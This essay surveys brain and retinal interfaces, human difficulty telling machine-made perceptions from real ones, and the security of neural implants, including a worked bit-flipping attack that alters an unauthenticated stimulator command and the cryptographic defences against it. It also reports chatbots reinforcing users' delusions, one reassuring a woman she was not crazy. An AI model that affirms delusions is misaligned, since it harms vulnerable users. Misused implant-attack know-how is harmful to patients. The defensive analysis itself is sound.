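The 28-letter warning "I am system X, do not board the train" would take almost a minute to send at the speed of the three-shape test, assuming the user could recognise the whole alphabet that quickly, which nobody has shown. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long and would take about 14 minutes at 0.6 bits per second, so the device would have to check the signature for the user. A slow channel could still carry an alarm, because a single flash is enough if the user already knows what it means.

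### Stimulation deeper in the brain

Deep brain stimulators treat Parkinson's disease, tremor and some other disorders. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. Doctors have used them for decades, and estimates put the number of recipients above 200,000. Most users do not perceive the signal itself, only its effects, such as a hand that shakes less or easier movement.

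Stimulation in the wrong place can abruptly change a person's mood. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became profoundly sad within seconds of stimulation through one electrode contact and said she no longer wanted to live. The sadness disappeared less than two minutes after the doctors stopped the stimulation. Her mood affected what she said about her life, but there is no sign that anyone could have chosen the particular thoughts she expressed.

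Focused ultrasound can reach deep areas of the brain without an implant. Doctors use it at high intensity to relieve tremor by destroying a small piece of brain tissue. At much lower intensity, it can alter brain activity without destroying tissue. In a 2016 experiment by Wonhye Lee and colleagues, some volunteers saw flashes when the researchers aimed low-intensity ultrasound at the visual cortex. This use is still experimental and requires equipment positioned carefully against the head. The pulses can also make a faint sound, so researchers have to rule out that volunteers are reacting to the noise.

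### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A neural interface records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* separates "read-out" systems, which record, from "write-in" systems, which stimulate. News reports about brain implants often blur the two, and much of the most impressive recent progress has been in read-out.

Neuralink's existing implant records brain activity so that people with paralysis can control a computer. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies, and that US regulators have allowed it to begin a larger trial. In October 2026 the company announced that a participant with the motor neuron disease ALS had produced 75 words a minute from brain signals in the first week of use. About one word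 in 17 was wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The result comes from one person, and the company has not said what kind of task the participant was given.

By the same rough estimate as for print, 75 words a minute is 7.5 bits per second, about 12 times the best rate at which Beauchamp and colleagues sent shapes into the brain. But a device that reads from the brain quickly is little help in building one that writes to it quickly. Speech decoders generally record from areas that control the mouth and throat, and use software to work out which words the person is trying to say. Stimulating those areas would be more likely to disturb the person's speech or make a muscle twitch than to make them understand a sentence.

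Devices that send signals into the brain or sensory nerves use simple maps in the nervous system. Position along the cochlea corresponds to pitch, and position in the visual cortex corresponds to a place in the field of view. Researchers have found no comparable map that would let them produce a specific thought, such as that a train is dangerous, by stimulating a few chosen points.

Researchers have sent words to a brain only as code. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues transmitted "hola" and "ciao" from India to France at about two bits a minute. A magnetic coil held against the receiver's head made the receiver see a flash of light for each 1 and no flash for each 0. The receiver reported the flashes, and a computer converted the reports back into letters.

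Some newer deep brain stimulators record brain activity and adjust the current in response. They control symptoms and carry no messages, but they let software decide from moment to moment how to stimulate a person's brain. Security has not kept up with these abilities, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026). Someone who uses a Neuralink implant to ask a chatbot a question still has to read the answer on a screen or listen to it.

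## Can people tell whether something they perceive was produced by a machine?

People can often tell when a machine produced something they perceive, but not reliably, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. People wearing headsets have reached for blocks that were not there, and have failed to notice when the headset replaced its view of the room with a reconstruction. Patients have described some effects of brain stimulation as plainly foreign and others as their own wishes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short sessions in laboratories and operating theatres. No known experiment has tested whether people can recognise an AI's message when it arrives as a perception.

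### Four tricks in one headset

In the most detailed headset experiment, *Is It Real?* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues asked 26 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to evaluate Apple Vision Pro apps that help with everyday tasks. The apps did help, but they also showed things that were not there. The researchers were simulating an attacker who had tampered with an ordinary app, so their apps used only the permissions that such apps normally have.

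In a building task, a headset placed virtual copies of three real blocks among the originals. Touching a copy made it vanish and started a ten-second advertisement. All 26 participants touched at least one copy. A few did so out of curiosity, but 22 mistook a copy for a real block at least once, and five of them made this mistake with all three.

In the tidying task, virtual objects hid real ones. Virtual flowers turned a rubbish bin into a flowerpot, virtual pens disguised a water cup, and virtual fruit covered a filing tray. Participants who could not find an object gave up on that part of the job: 22 for the bin, 17 for the cup and seven for the tray. Eleven people said they could tell the flowers were virtual, but they assumed the whole flowerpot was too and never considered that something real might be underneath.

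In the shopping task, participants chose between pairs of identical T-shirts, notebooks and bags. The headset showed an attractive design on the more expensive item and an ugly or hostile design on the cheaper one. Between tasks, participants followed arrows across the room, and the headset displayed a wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes in their way.

| Task | What the headset added | People affected, out of 26 | Did they believe it was real? |
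|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Copies of real blocks | 26 touched a copy | 22 did at least once |
| Tidying | Flowers over a bin | 22 gave up on the bin | At least 11 knew the flowers were virtual |
| Shopping | Designs on identical goods | 22 or 23, depending on the product | Many knew the designs were virtual |
| Walking | Obstacles | 23 walked round one | 3 did |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but these figures measure very different things. The figure for the tidying task covers only the bin, the most effective of the three disguises. In the walking task, 88% of participants changed their route, but only 12% took an obstacle for a real one. The other 20 people who made a detour were arguably being sensible, since it was only a few extra steps and, as one of them pointed out, the image "might be hiding something real underneath". The shopping result is also less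 alarming than it looks, because the two products differed in almost nothing but their design. People can like a pattern while knowing that a computer drew it, and no one was spending real money.

The experiment had no session without the tricks. The researchers argue that it did not need one, because nobody would make a detour on a clear path and people would pick each of two identical products about half the time. That is reasonable for the path, but the products had different prices, and most shoppers would presumably take the cheaper of two identical shirts. A session with obviously artificial obstacles would also have helped, by showing how many people walk round a virtual table even when it looks fake.

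No participant's first explanation for the strange events was an attack. When the advertisements appeared, seven people blamed a bug and another seven correctly thought the advertisements were part of the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers testing apps in a laboratory have much more reason to expect bugs than attacks. Still, one participant said afterwards that they had not known such systems could pose security risks, and many headset buyers probably don't know either.

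Participants found the shopping and walking apps more plausible and easier to use than the others, so a manipulation need not make an app feel wrong. The researchers also conclude that the most successful tricks were the hardest to detect, but their results don't support this, because most people knew that the obstacles were virtual and the success rates hardly differed between tasks.

The sample was small and fairly uniform, with 26 participants aged 20 to 38 who all had links to a university. With so few people, the 85% who mistook a block for a real one could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 66% to 94%. The researchers had also modelled the blocks in advance and aligned the copies by hand, so the experiment does not show that an app could copy whatever is on someone's table.

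Participants found touch a much better test than sight. The headset's cameras make real objects look slightly artificial too, which hides some of the flaws in virtual ones. But touch doesn't help with a voice or a floating sentence, because nobody expects to feel either.

### Does it help to know that something is wrong?

A virtual object can affect what people do even if it doesn't look real. In the 2023 study *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues had 21 people watch a computer monitor through a headset and click as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. The researchers then made the headset display its own green box while the real one was still red. They drew it slightly out of place and partly transparent so that the real box remained visible. Fifteen of the 21 people still clicked.

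This study included a round in which people wore the headset but saw no virtual objects, and nobody clicked too early. The false box therefore probably caused the mistakes. The researchers never tested harmless virtual objects, which might also distract people, so the study does not show how much malice matters. They also presented the attacks in a fixed order.

Seven of the 20 people whose interviews survived at first mistook a false sound from the headset for one in the room, and one thought somebody's phone was ringing. Fourteen initially attributed the strange events to glitches. Two worked out the full purpose of the study, but the attacks still affected them.

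People who have learned to doubt what a headset shows may also hesitate over things that are real. In the round with the attacks, participants were slow on 39% of the clicks where nothing false appeared, compared with about 6% in the earlier round. The 39% includes each person's first click, which came before any attack, but Cheng and colleagues report that people became slower and more cautious after the attacks began.

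In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) went further and replaced the whole scene. Their headset first showed live video of the room, then switched to a three-dimensional reconstruction, manipulated it, and switched back. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation. The researchers then told participants about the manipulation and repeated the test, and they still could not detect the switch. A result of zero out of 20 is compatible with about one person in seven being able to notice, but it is good evidence that a warning alone does not enable people to see the difference.

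*Consciousness and the Invention of Morel* describes an earlier technique called substitutional reality, in which a headset switches between live video and scenes recorded beforehand in the same place. Wearers experience the two as continuous and can even see themselves in a recording.

People notice large changes. *UnReal?* reports a virtual-reality experiment in which participants rated how real a scene seemed as the researchers altered it. When the researchers made things grow, the average rating fell from 75 for the normal scene to about 10 for the most extreme version. Small changes to things that people have no reason to examine are harder to catch. *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a test in which a headset relabelled the hospital in a model town as a hotel. Two of the three testers did not realise that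 the name on the building was false, and they drove a toy car to the wrong building. Three people are far too few to estimate a rate, and the headset also changed another building's label and added virtual road signs and roadblocks.

Someone wearing a headset can take it off if they think to, but someone with an implant might depend more on what they can tell from the experience itself.

### How the mind decides what is real

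Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for how people judge whether an experience came from the world or from their own mind. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term in a 1981 paper about memory. They proposed that memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, whereas memories of imagined events retain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. Someone who cannot remember whether they locked the door or only meant to might try to recall how the key felt. They can also reason from other evidence, such as the key being in their pocket.

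This process makes mistakes. In an experiment with pairs of words, *Monitoring what is real* found that people misremembered imagined words as ones they had seen or heard more often than the reverse. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* explains that some researchers use "reality monitoring" only for memory and call the same problem in perception "reality testing". Others now use one name for both.

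People can also make the opposite mistake and take a machine's output for their own imagination. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while a hidden projector showed faint pictures of the same objects in the same place. None of them realized they were seeing projected pictures.

Later researchers found this effect harder to reproduce, and some found the opposite. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, suggest that Perky may have tested too few people. They also suggest that hardly anyone in 1910 would have expected a hidden projector. If so, people's judgments of what is real may depend partly on which machines they know about.

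Dijkstra and Fleming ran a modern version online. Participants looked at flickering noise and imagined a pattern of tilted stripes. On the tenth attempt, the researchers slowly added real stripes to the noise, just strong enough to be visible, and then asked whether the stripes had been real or imagined. Each person saw real stripes only once, because anyone who knew they could appear would start looking for them.

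The 272 people included in the analysis were more likely to call the stripes real when they matched the imagined ones (41%) than when they tilted the other way (25%). Those who called matching stripes real also rated their imagery on that attempt as more vivid, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale against 2.2 for the others. In a second experiment, the researchers added no stripes, but 40 of 339 people still reported real ones. These people also reported more vivid imagery than those who answered correctly.

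A simple model fits these results. Suppose that V is the strength of the imagined pattern, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, and α is the weight the brain gives that signal. If the two patterns match, their strengths add up, and the person judges the experience to be real when the total passes a threshold T:

V + αX > T

For example, if the threshold is 2.5 and α is 1, an imagined pattern of strength 2 and a matching faint real pattern of strength 1 add up to 3, so the person thinks the stripes are real. If the patterns tilt in different directions, they do not add up, and neither reaches 2.5 by itself. The full model also includes random variation, so the same person can give different answers on different occasions.

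The total does not show where its parts came from. An implant that stimulated the visual system would presumably add to the same total, and Dijkstra and Fleming warn that brain stimulation or virtual reality could leave people less able to tell the real from the unreal than they would like to believe. But this prediction comes from an experiment with barely visible stripes, which are much harder to see than most things in daily life. The researchers had to exclude almost a third of the people they recruited, mostly because those people could not see the stripes well enough.

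*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), a brain-imaging study, found that the brain may combine signals from imagination and perception in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on its underside. Participants' judgements of what was real followed the combined strength of these signals. According to Scientific American, the region was more active when participants reported seeing a pattern, whether or not one was there. The study also linked the decision about what was real to areas further forward in the brain, including the anterior insula.

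It is too early to call any of these areas a reality detector. In the 2025 study, activity in the anterior insula rose when people judged a pattern to be real. *When fakes feel real* (2026), which tested AI-generated faces, reports that lower activity in the anterior insula went with higher ratings of realness. The results may not conflict, because deciding whether stripes are present is a different task from deciding whether a face belongs to an actual person. Still, they make it unlikely that a scanner could simply read out whether a perception is genuine.

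Vividness can't fully explain how people tell what is real from what they imagine either. The philosopher David Hume proposed in 1739 that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. But *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, and that they can often move an imagined object at will, which they usually can't do with a real one. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, doubt that control is enough to make the distinction, because some mental images arise involuntarily and people also use deliberate attention when they look at real things. They suggest that the brain combines several clues and weights them differently depending on the situation.

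If that is right, machine-made perceptions would be hard to classify, because reality monitoring mainly separates the world from the imagination, and a signal from an implant belongs fully to neither. A sentence in someone's view that they did not summon and cannot move would have two of the usual signs of being real. It would also be real in one sense, because a real device would have caused it.

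### What patients report when a current causes the experience

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate small areas to find out what each one does, so patients can describe experiences that have a known electrical cause. The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield often made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. When he asked them about it, they would answer, "I didn't do that. You did."

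In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported a very different experience in seven patients having operations for brain tumours. When the surgeons stimulated parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand or a foot, or to speak. They used words such as "desire" without prompting. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved. One patient said, "I moved my mouth, I talked, what did I say?" But the researchers recorded no muscle activity.

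When Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, which is further forward, patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having done so. This was the opposite of the other result, in which patients felt they had acted when they had not. Neither group could have worked out what had happened by examining their own experience more closely.

Perceptions can also change in ways that patients recognise as odd. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a man whose doctors had placed electrodes on parts of his fusiform gyrus that respond strongly to faces, to find the source of his epileptic seizures. When the researchers turned on the current, the face of the person in front of him seemed to droop and shift. "You just turned into somebody else," he said. Other objects changed much less, and pretending to stimulate him had no effect. In a 2014 study of ten patients by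 Vinitha Rangarajan and colleagues, only stimulation on the right side of the brain distorted faces.

The man had every reason to think the current caused what he saw, because he was in hospital, he knew about the electrodes, and faces do not normally melt. If the face had changed into a more believable one, he might not have been surprised. The melting face is like the headset scenes that grew absurdly, while a believable face would be more like the false name on the hospital in the model town.

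People may also attribute a feeling caused by electrical brain stimulation to something around them. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated part of the frontal lobe of a 16-year-old girl, who laughed and felt amused. Each time, she gave a different explanation based on whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or how funny the doctors were just standing around.

These cases show that stimulation can produce a wish or a feeling that seems to belong to the person, but not that anyone can choose a specific thought and insert it. The wishes were simple ones about moving part of the body, the surgeons discovered the effects by trying different places, and there were few patients. The patients also knew that someone was stimulating their brains. People with an implant that worked in the background all day would have fewer reminders of the stimulation, but no one has tested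 whether they would confuse its effects with their own intentions.

### Pictures that tilt a choice without looking wrong

A machine can also influence people's judgements through an ordinary image on a screen. Tiny changes to a picture, calculated with the help of a neural network, can make an image-recognition system label a vase as a cat. People looking at the altered picture still see a vase, and researchers long assumed that such changes had no effect on humans.

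In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed people two versions of the same picture with different hidden changes and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat to anyone, but participants had to choose one and could take as long as they wanted. They picked the version that the researchers had altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

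With changes that small, the effect was only a few percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Google DeepMind says participants typically felt that their choices were arbitrary. This failure differs from mistaking a virtual block for a real one because there was no false object to detect. Participants correctly recognized the vase, and the hidden changes affected only a decision they had no good reason to make either way.

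Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found much stronger effects the same year. They altered pictures using networks trained to resist misleading changes, which respond to images more like people than ordinary networks do. The researchers could make people put a picture in the wrong category, and could often choose which one. The changes disrupted people's judgments almost as much as they disrupted the networks' own. Changes made with ordinary networks had very little effect under the same conditions.

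However, Gaziv and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images, some of which a careful viewer could see. Their participants also chose from a short list of categories, such as types of animal, and could not pick up the object or walk around it. Neither study changed a belief that mattered to anyone, or tested whether the effect lasted after the picture disappeared.

A small effect could still matter to someone who reaches many people. If a hidden change led 52 rather than 50 out of every 100 undecided people to choose one option, 20,000 more people in a million would choose it, yet no individual could detect the influence by examining their own choice. No one knows whether these laboratory effects also occur in shops or polling stations. A headset that redraws the whole room could in principle apply similar changes to everything its wearer sees, although there is no sign that any manufacturer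 does this. AI systems already persuade people with words, which is a simpler method.

### Locke on the strength of a conviction

The philosopher John Locke considered a version of this problem in a chapter on "enthusiasm" that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700 (book IV, chapter 19). The word then described people who believed that God had spoken to them privately. Locke accepted that anything God reveals must be true, but he asked how these people could tell that God had put a particular idea into their minds.

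People who claimed to have had a revelation said they felt it too strongly to doubt it. Locke replied that this reasoning is circular: they believe the idea firmly because it is a revelation, and they take it for a revelation because they believe it firmly. A false belief can feel just as strong as a true one, or in Locke's words, "crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight". He gave the example of St Paul, who had felt certain he was doing right when he persecuted Christians.

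The argument applies to any unseen sender. Suppose someone suddenly feels sure that system X is warning them about a train. The feeling might come from X, from an impostor controlling an implant, or from the person's own mind. It supports one of these explanations over another only if that source would be more likely to produce it. An impostor with the same access as X could produce the same feeling, so the strength of the feeling would not help the person tell X from the impostor.

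The strength of an experience does give people some evidence of its source. On Dijkstra and Fleming's account, the brain constantly uses signal strength to tell real objects from imagined ones, and it is usually right because real objects produce stronger signals. Locke could have accepted this. The method works because few other things produce strong signals, so it becomes less reliable once a device can produce them too. Even when it works, it only suggests that an experience came from outside the mind and cannot identify the sender.

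The closest experimental test of Locke's point is *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024). Participants looked for faint stripes in noise while imagining the same stripes, different ones or nothing, and said how sure they were after each answer. Imagining the same stripes made them more likely to say that real stripes were there. Their confidence shifted along with this error, though they should have felt less sure if they had sensed that imagination was misleading them. The researchers found this in 102 people and again in another 111.

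When the researchers asked at the end, some participants realised that imagining the stripes had affected their answers in general. But people with more of this insight were no better at adjusting their confidence from one answer to the next. Similarly, the participants in *SwitchAR* knew that the headset had deceived them but could not identify when it happened.

Desmurget's patients are a more dramatic example, because stimulation from an electrode convinced them that they had moved or spoken. But Penfield's patients knew at once that they were not the ones moving their hands, so Locke's argument does not show that people can learn nothing from how an experience feels. If an experience feels foreign, that can be a good reason to look for an outside cause, but it is not proof, since people with certain mental illnesses experience their own thoughts as foreign. The absence of that feeling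 is even weaker evidence that there is no outside cause.

Locke's remedy was to look for evidence outside the conviction, as he noted the biblical prophets had done. Moses saw a burning bush and heard a voice, but still wanted a further sign before going to Pharaoh. Gideon also asked for a sign after an angel told him to free Israel. An out-of-band check follows the same principle, but the sign has to arrive by a different route from the message, because a visual implant that could display a warning could presumably fake a confirming sign too.

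### When someone believes an AI is speaking to them without a device

Some people become convinced that an AI is talking to them through the air or placing thoughts in their head, although they have no implant and are not using a headset, phone or speaker. The experience can be very frightening, and they may hear a voice as clearly as any other, so telling them they are making it up is unkind and usually wrong. But no known technology lets an AI communicate with them in this way. Devices that send signals to the brain need surgery or equipment held close to the head, and even they cannot deliver the meaning of a sentence.

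Such beliefs are much older than AI. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary of London's Bethlem Hospital, published an account of James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with a machine called the Air Loom. The psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients' "influencing machines" in 1919. People have since described radio, television, satellites and the internet in similar ways. Someone who has a strange experience looks for an explanation, and often thinks of the most impressive technology of the day.

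The recent clinical evidence is mostly about chatbots used on ordinary screens. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, but she had slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed. The chatbot had reassured her she was not crazy. She recovered with treatment in hospital, although the problem later returned for a time.

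Larger studies are only beginning. Danish researchers including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a note in a record can't establish that the chatbot made anyone worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them were ill before they used ChatGPT.

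None of this establishes how often people believe that an AI is contacting them without a device, or whether chatbots make that belief more common. It does suggest that asking a chatbot is the wrong way to check the belief. A system that tends to agree with its user may confirm it, and the system's answer is not evidence of where the voice is coming from.

Someone who hears a voice that others cannot hear has good reason to see a doctor, and doesn't have to decide first whether the voice comes from an AI. Hearing such a voice is not always a sign of serious mental illness. Lack of sleep, bereavement, drugs, some medicines, epilepsy and hearing loss can all cause it, and a doctor can look for these and treat many of them. If the cause is psychosis, treatment often helps, and people treated early tend to do better. Someone with a hearing aid or an implant should also ask the clinic that fitted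 it to check for a fault.

It also helps to tell a trusted person, who can listen without mocking the belief or agreeing with it, and can go along to the appointment. In the meantime, the person hearing the voice should not act on anything it tells them to do. If it tells them to hurt themselves or someone else, or if they feel unsafe, they should call emergency services or a crisis line immediately.

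## How can neural and retinal devices be attacked, and what does encryption protect?

People cannot reliably tell where an experience came from by how it feels, so a device that produces experiences has to accept signals only from the right source. At least one commercial brain stimulator accepted unauthorized commands that researchers sent in a laboratory with home-made antennas. No attack on a patient's neural implant is publicly known. Encryption, combined with several other checks, can stop strangers from reading or altering what a device receives, but it does not restrict a sender who already has permission.

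Security researchers began studying attacks on neural devices before most of today's devices existed. In 2009 Tamara Denning, Yoky Matsuoka and Tadayoshi Kohno published what Bagley and colleagues count as the first paper on "neurosecurity", the protection of devices connected to the nervous system. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues described "brainjacking", the unauthorized control of someone's brain implant. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the patient. A blind attack, such as switching a stimulator off, requires knowing nothing about the patient. A targeted attack uses details such as the patient's diagnosis, and might worsen particular symptoms or alter the patient's mood.

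### From the cloud to the tissue

An AI assistant might one day send a sentence to someone with a visual implant. A model on a company's server would produce the text and send it to a phone. A processor worn on the body would then turn the letters into a pattern of stimulation and transmit it by radio to the implant, whose electrodes would pass current into the tissue. The maker's software updates would follow much of the same route.

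Someone could tamper with a device's chip, or with the low-level software stored on it (firmware), during manufacture or shipping. Bagley and colleagues cite a precedent from other electronics, in which intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, added monitoring hardware and resealed the packages.

At the cloud stage, an attacker who stole one administrator's login could expose every customer's recordings. Brain recordings are unusually hard to make anonymous, because people's patterns of brain activity differ enough to identify them. People also can't change their brain activity after a leak, as they could a password.

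The phone connected to a brain implant is a weak point because it also runs other companies' apps. Some phone makers stop issuing security updates after a couple of years, while *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) gives an implant's design life as 12 to 15 years. A user could go through several phones with one implant, and would have to connect each new phone to it safely.

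A stranger within range of the radio link might listen to it, block it or send false commands. Whether false commands work depends partly on the implant, and older medical devices often treat anyone who can connect as authorized. The possible harm also depends on where the electrodes are. An attacker who controlled the projector in PRIMA glasses could put false shapes in the centre of the user's vision, but could not directly cause sadness, because the chip stimulates only the retina. An attacker who controlled a deep brain stimulator might affect movement or mood, but could not put a sentence into the person's mind.

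| Stage | What could go wrong | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and delivery | Someone alters a chip or its firmware | Real cases in other electronics |
| Cloud service | A stolen login exposes recordings or changes settings | Real breaches at cloud providers |
| Phone or worn processor | Malicious software sends false commands | A familiar problem on phones, with no known case involving a neural implant |
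| Radio link | A stranger reads, forges or repeats commands | Laboratory work on a commercial brain stimulator |
| Implant | False requests change settings or drain the battery | Laboratory work on heart implants and insulin pumps |
| Tissue | Harmful or misleading stimulation | Side effects of treatment, and simulated attacks |

### What researchers have done and what they have only imagined

The most direct evidence comes from *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (Marin, Singelée and colleagues, 2018). Using inexpensive equipment, the team worked out the private protocol, or set of message rules, between a widely used neurostimulator and its programmer, the device doctors use to change its settings. According to Elektor Magazine's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface*, the messages were not encrypted and the stimulator did not check that commands came from a genuine programmer,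 so the team could imitate one.

The maker seems to have relied on keeping the protocol secret, according to a summary of the research also titled *Securing wireless neurostimulators* (2018). This is a weak defence, because anyone who works out the protocol from one device can use it on every patient with the same model. However, the study covered only one product, which the researchers did not name, and an attacker would have needed equipment near the patient.

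Brain devices probably often lacked encryption around 2020. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey from that year in which none of seven devices encrypted its data. Several of the seven were research chips, and Neuralink had not yet put its device in a person, although Schroder and colleagues describe them all as leading products on the market. The survey is too old to show whether current devices encrypt their data.

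Other experiments have attacked devices that record from the brain, such as EEG headsets, which pick up brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers aimed radio signals at EEG equipment. Its wires acted as antennas, and it recorded the signals as brain activity. Bagley and colleagues report that the attack worked through walls at a range of about three metres and affected a virtual keyboard, a drone and a meditation program. Encryption would not have helped, because the false signal entered before the equipment had produced any data to encrypt.

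In a different attack, tiny disturbances added to EEG recordings made a virtual keyboard type any character the attacker chose. Someone with advanced ALS may have no way to communicate except through such a keyboard. An attacker could forge a statement in that person's name, and relatives would have little reason to doubt it.

Claims that hackers can read a bank PIN from someone's brain need more caution. *Mind the gap*, a 2025 article on the ethics of brain-implant trials, says that extracting PINs from EEG signals may be possible. In a 2012 experiment, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people in EEG headsets numbers, faces and other images. The recordings reduced the uncertainty about private information by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. That would help a thief, but it falls far short of reading out a number. *Mind the gap* also says that most ethics boards that approve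 implant trials have no cybersecurity expert, so they may overlook the risk of hacking.

Attacks on individual neurons remain hypothetical. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* describes eight ways an attacker might stimulate or silence neurons, such as recording a pattern of activity and replaying it later. The researchers tested them only in a simulation of part of a mouse's visual cortex. They derived the simulated neurons' connections from an artificial neural network trained to find the way out of a maze. Their results allow a comparison of how much each method disturbs the model, but they don't show what a mouse or a person would experience.

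Schroder and colleagues warn of an attack that could harvest thoughts and memories from a whole population. No existing implant can read thoughts in that general way, and very few people have an implant that connects to the internet.

In 2018 Pugh and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, attacks on patients' deep brain stimulators were still hypothetical, and none appears to have been publicly reported since. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if someone secretly switched off a stimulator, a doctor might reasonably suspect a flat battery or a worsening disease. Some people would certainly be willing to try such an attack. In 2008, vandals posted flashing images on the Epilepsy Foundation's online forum, apparently to trigger seizures in readers through their ordinary screens.

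### Building a secure link

A secure link starts with pairing, in which two devices establish that they should communicate. The maker can give each implant a secret key and sign a certificate for the matching public key. A phone then sends the implant a fresh random number, and the implant signs it with the secret key. A counterfeit without that key could not produce the signature. The implant also has to verify the phone, or a stranger's phone could pair with it.

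A thief's phone may also be genuine, so pairing needs some evidence, such as physical closeness, that these two particular devices belong together. Marin and colleagues proposed that the stimulator generate a key from a signal in the patient's body and pass it to the programmer through contact with the skin. Recent versions of Bluetooth can measure the distance between two devices, which helps defeat an attacker who relays messages between an implant and a distant phone.

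Next, the devices agree on a fresh secret key. They can do so even if someone is listening, using a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Both devices know a base g and a prime number p. The phone chooses a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, which is the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The implant chooses a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each device raises the number it receives to its own secret power, and both get the same result:

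(gᵇ)ᵃ mod p = (gᵃ)ᵇ mod p

For example, let g be 2 and p be 11, and let the phone choose 3 and the implant choose 4. The phone sends 2³, or 8. The implant calculates 2⁴, or 16, and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. The phone then calculates 5³, or 125, and the implant calculates 8⁴, or 4,096. Both leave a remainder of 4, so 4 is the shared secret. An eavesdropper who saw the 8 and the 5 could find the secret by trying every possibility, but real systems make this impractical by using numbers hundreds of digits long or a related method based on elliptic curves.

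An impostor between the devices could still carry out one exchange with the phone and another with the implant, then read every message it passes on. To prevent this, each device uses the private key that matches its certificate to sign the number it sends.

The devices can now encrypt their messages with the shared secret, but a stranger could still interfere with the link.

### How to change a command without reading it

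Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from modifying data, although Schroder and colleagues say it can. Suppose a stimulator receives its strength setting, from 0 to 15, as four bits, and a doctor sends 2, which is 0010 in binary.

Many systems encrypt a message by combining it with a stream of secret bits that only the sending device and the implant can generate. A 1 in the stream flips the corresponding bit of the message, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The implant applies the same stream again to recover the original. If a stranger flips the first bit of the encrypted message in transit, the first bit of the recovered message is flipped too.

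| Step | Bits | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's setting | 0010 | 2 |
| Secret stream | 1011 | |
| Encrypted message | 1001 | Hidden |
| Message after the stranger's change | 0001 | Hidden |
| Setting after the implant decrypts it | 1010 | 10 |

The strength has risen from 2 to 10, although the stranger never learned either number. To see why this works for any message, let m be the message, k the secret stream and d a number with a 1 wherever the stranger flips a bit. The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. The implant calculates:

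(m ⊕ k ⊕ d) ⊕ k = m ⊕ d

The secret stream cancels out, and the stranger's change remains. The stranger needs to know which bit controls the strength, but could learn this by studying another device of the same model. Flipping the first bit adds 8 to any setting below 8 and subtracts 8 from any other, so a stranger who knew the patient's usual setting could predict the result. Some other types of encryption turn an altered message into nonsense, but a stimulator that acted on such a message would also be dangerous.

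*Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2022 article in German, describes attacks on integrity, such as altered settings and commands, as probably the most serious kind. The standard remedy is an authentication tag, a number that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The implant recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two differ. Someone who alters the message without knowing the key has to guess the new tag, and each guess at a t-bit tag has a 1 in 2ᵗ chance of being right. That is 1 in 16 for a four-bit tag and about 1 in 18 billion billion for a 64-bit tag. Widely used methods encrypt a message and compute its tag together, so makers have little reason to leave the tag out.

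Unlike a digital signature, a tag cannot show which of the two devices produced a disputed command, because both hold the key that creates the tags.

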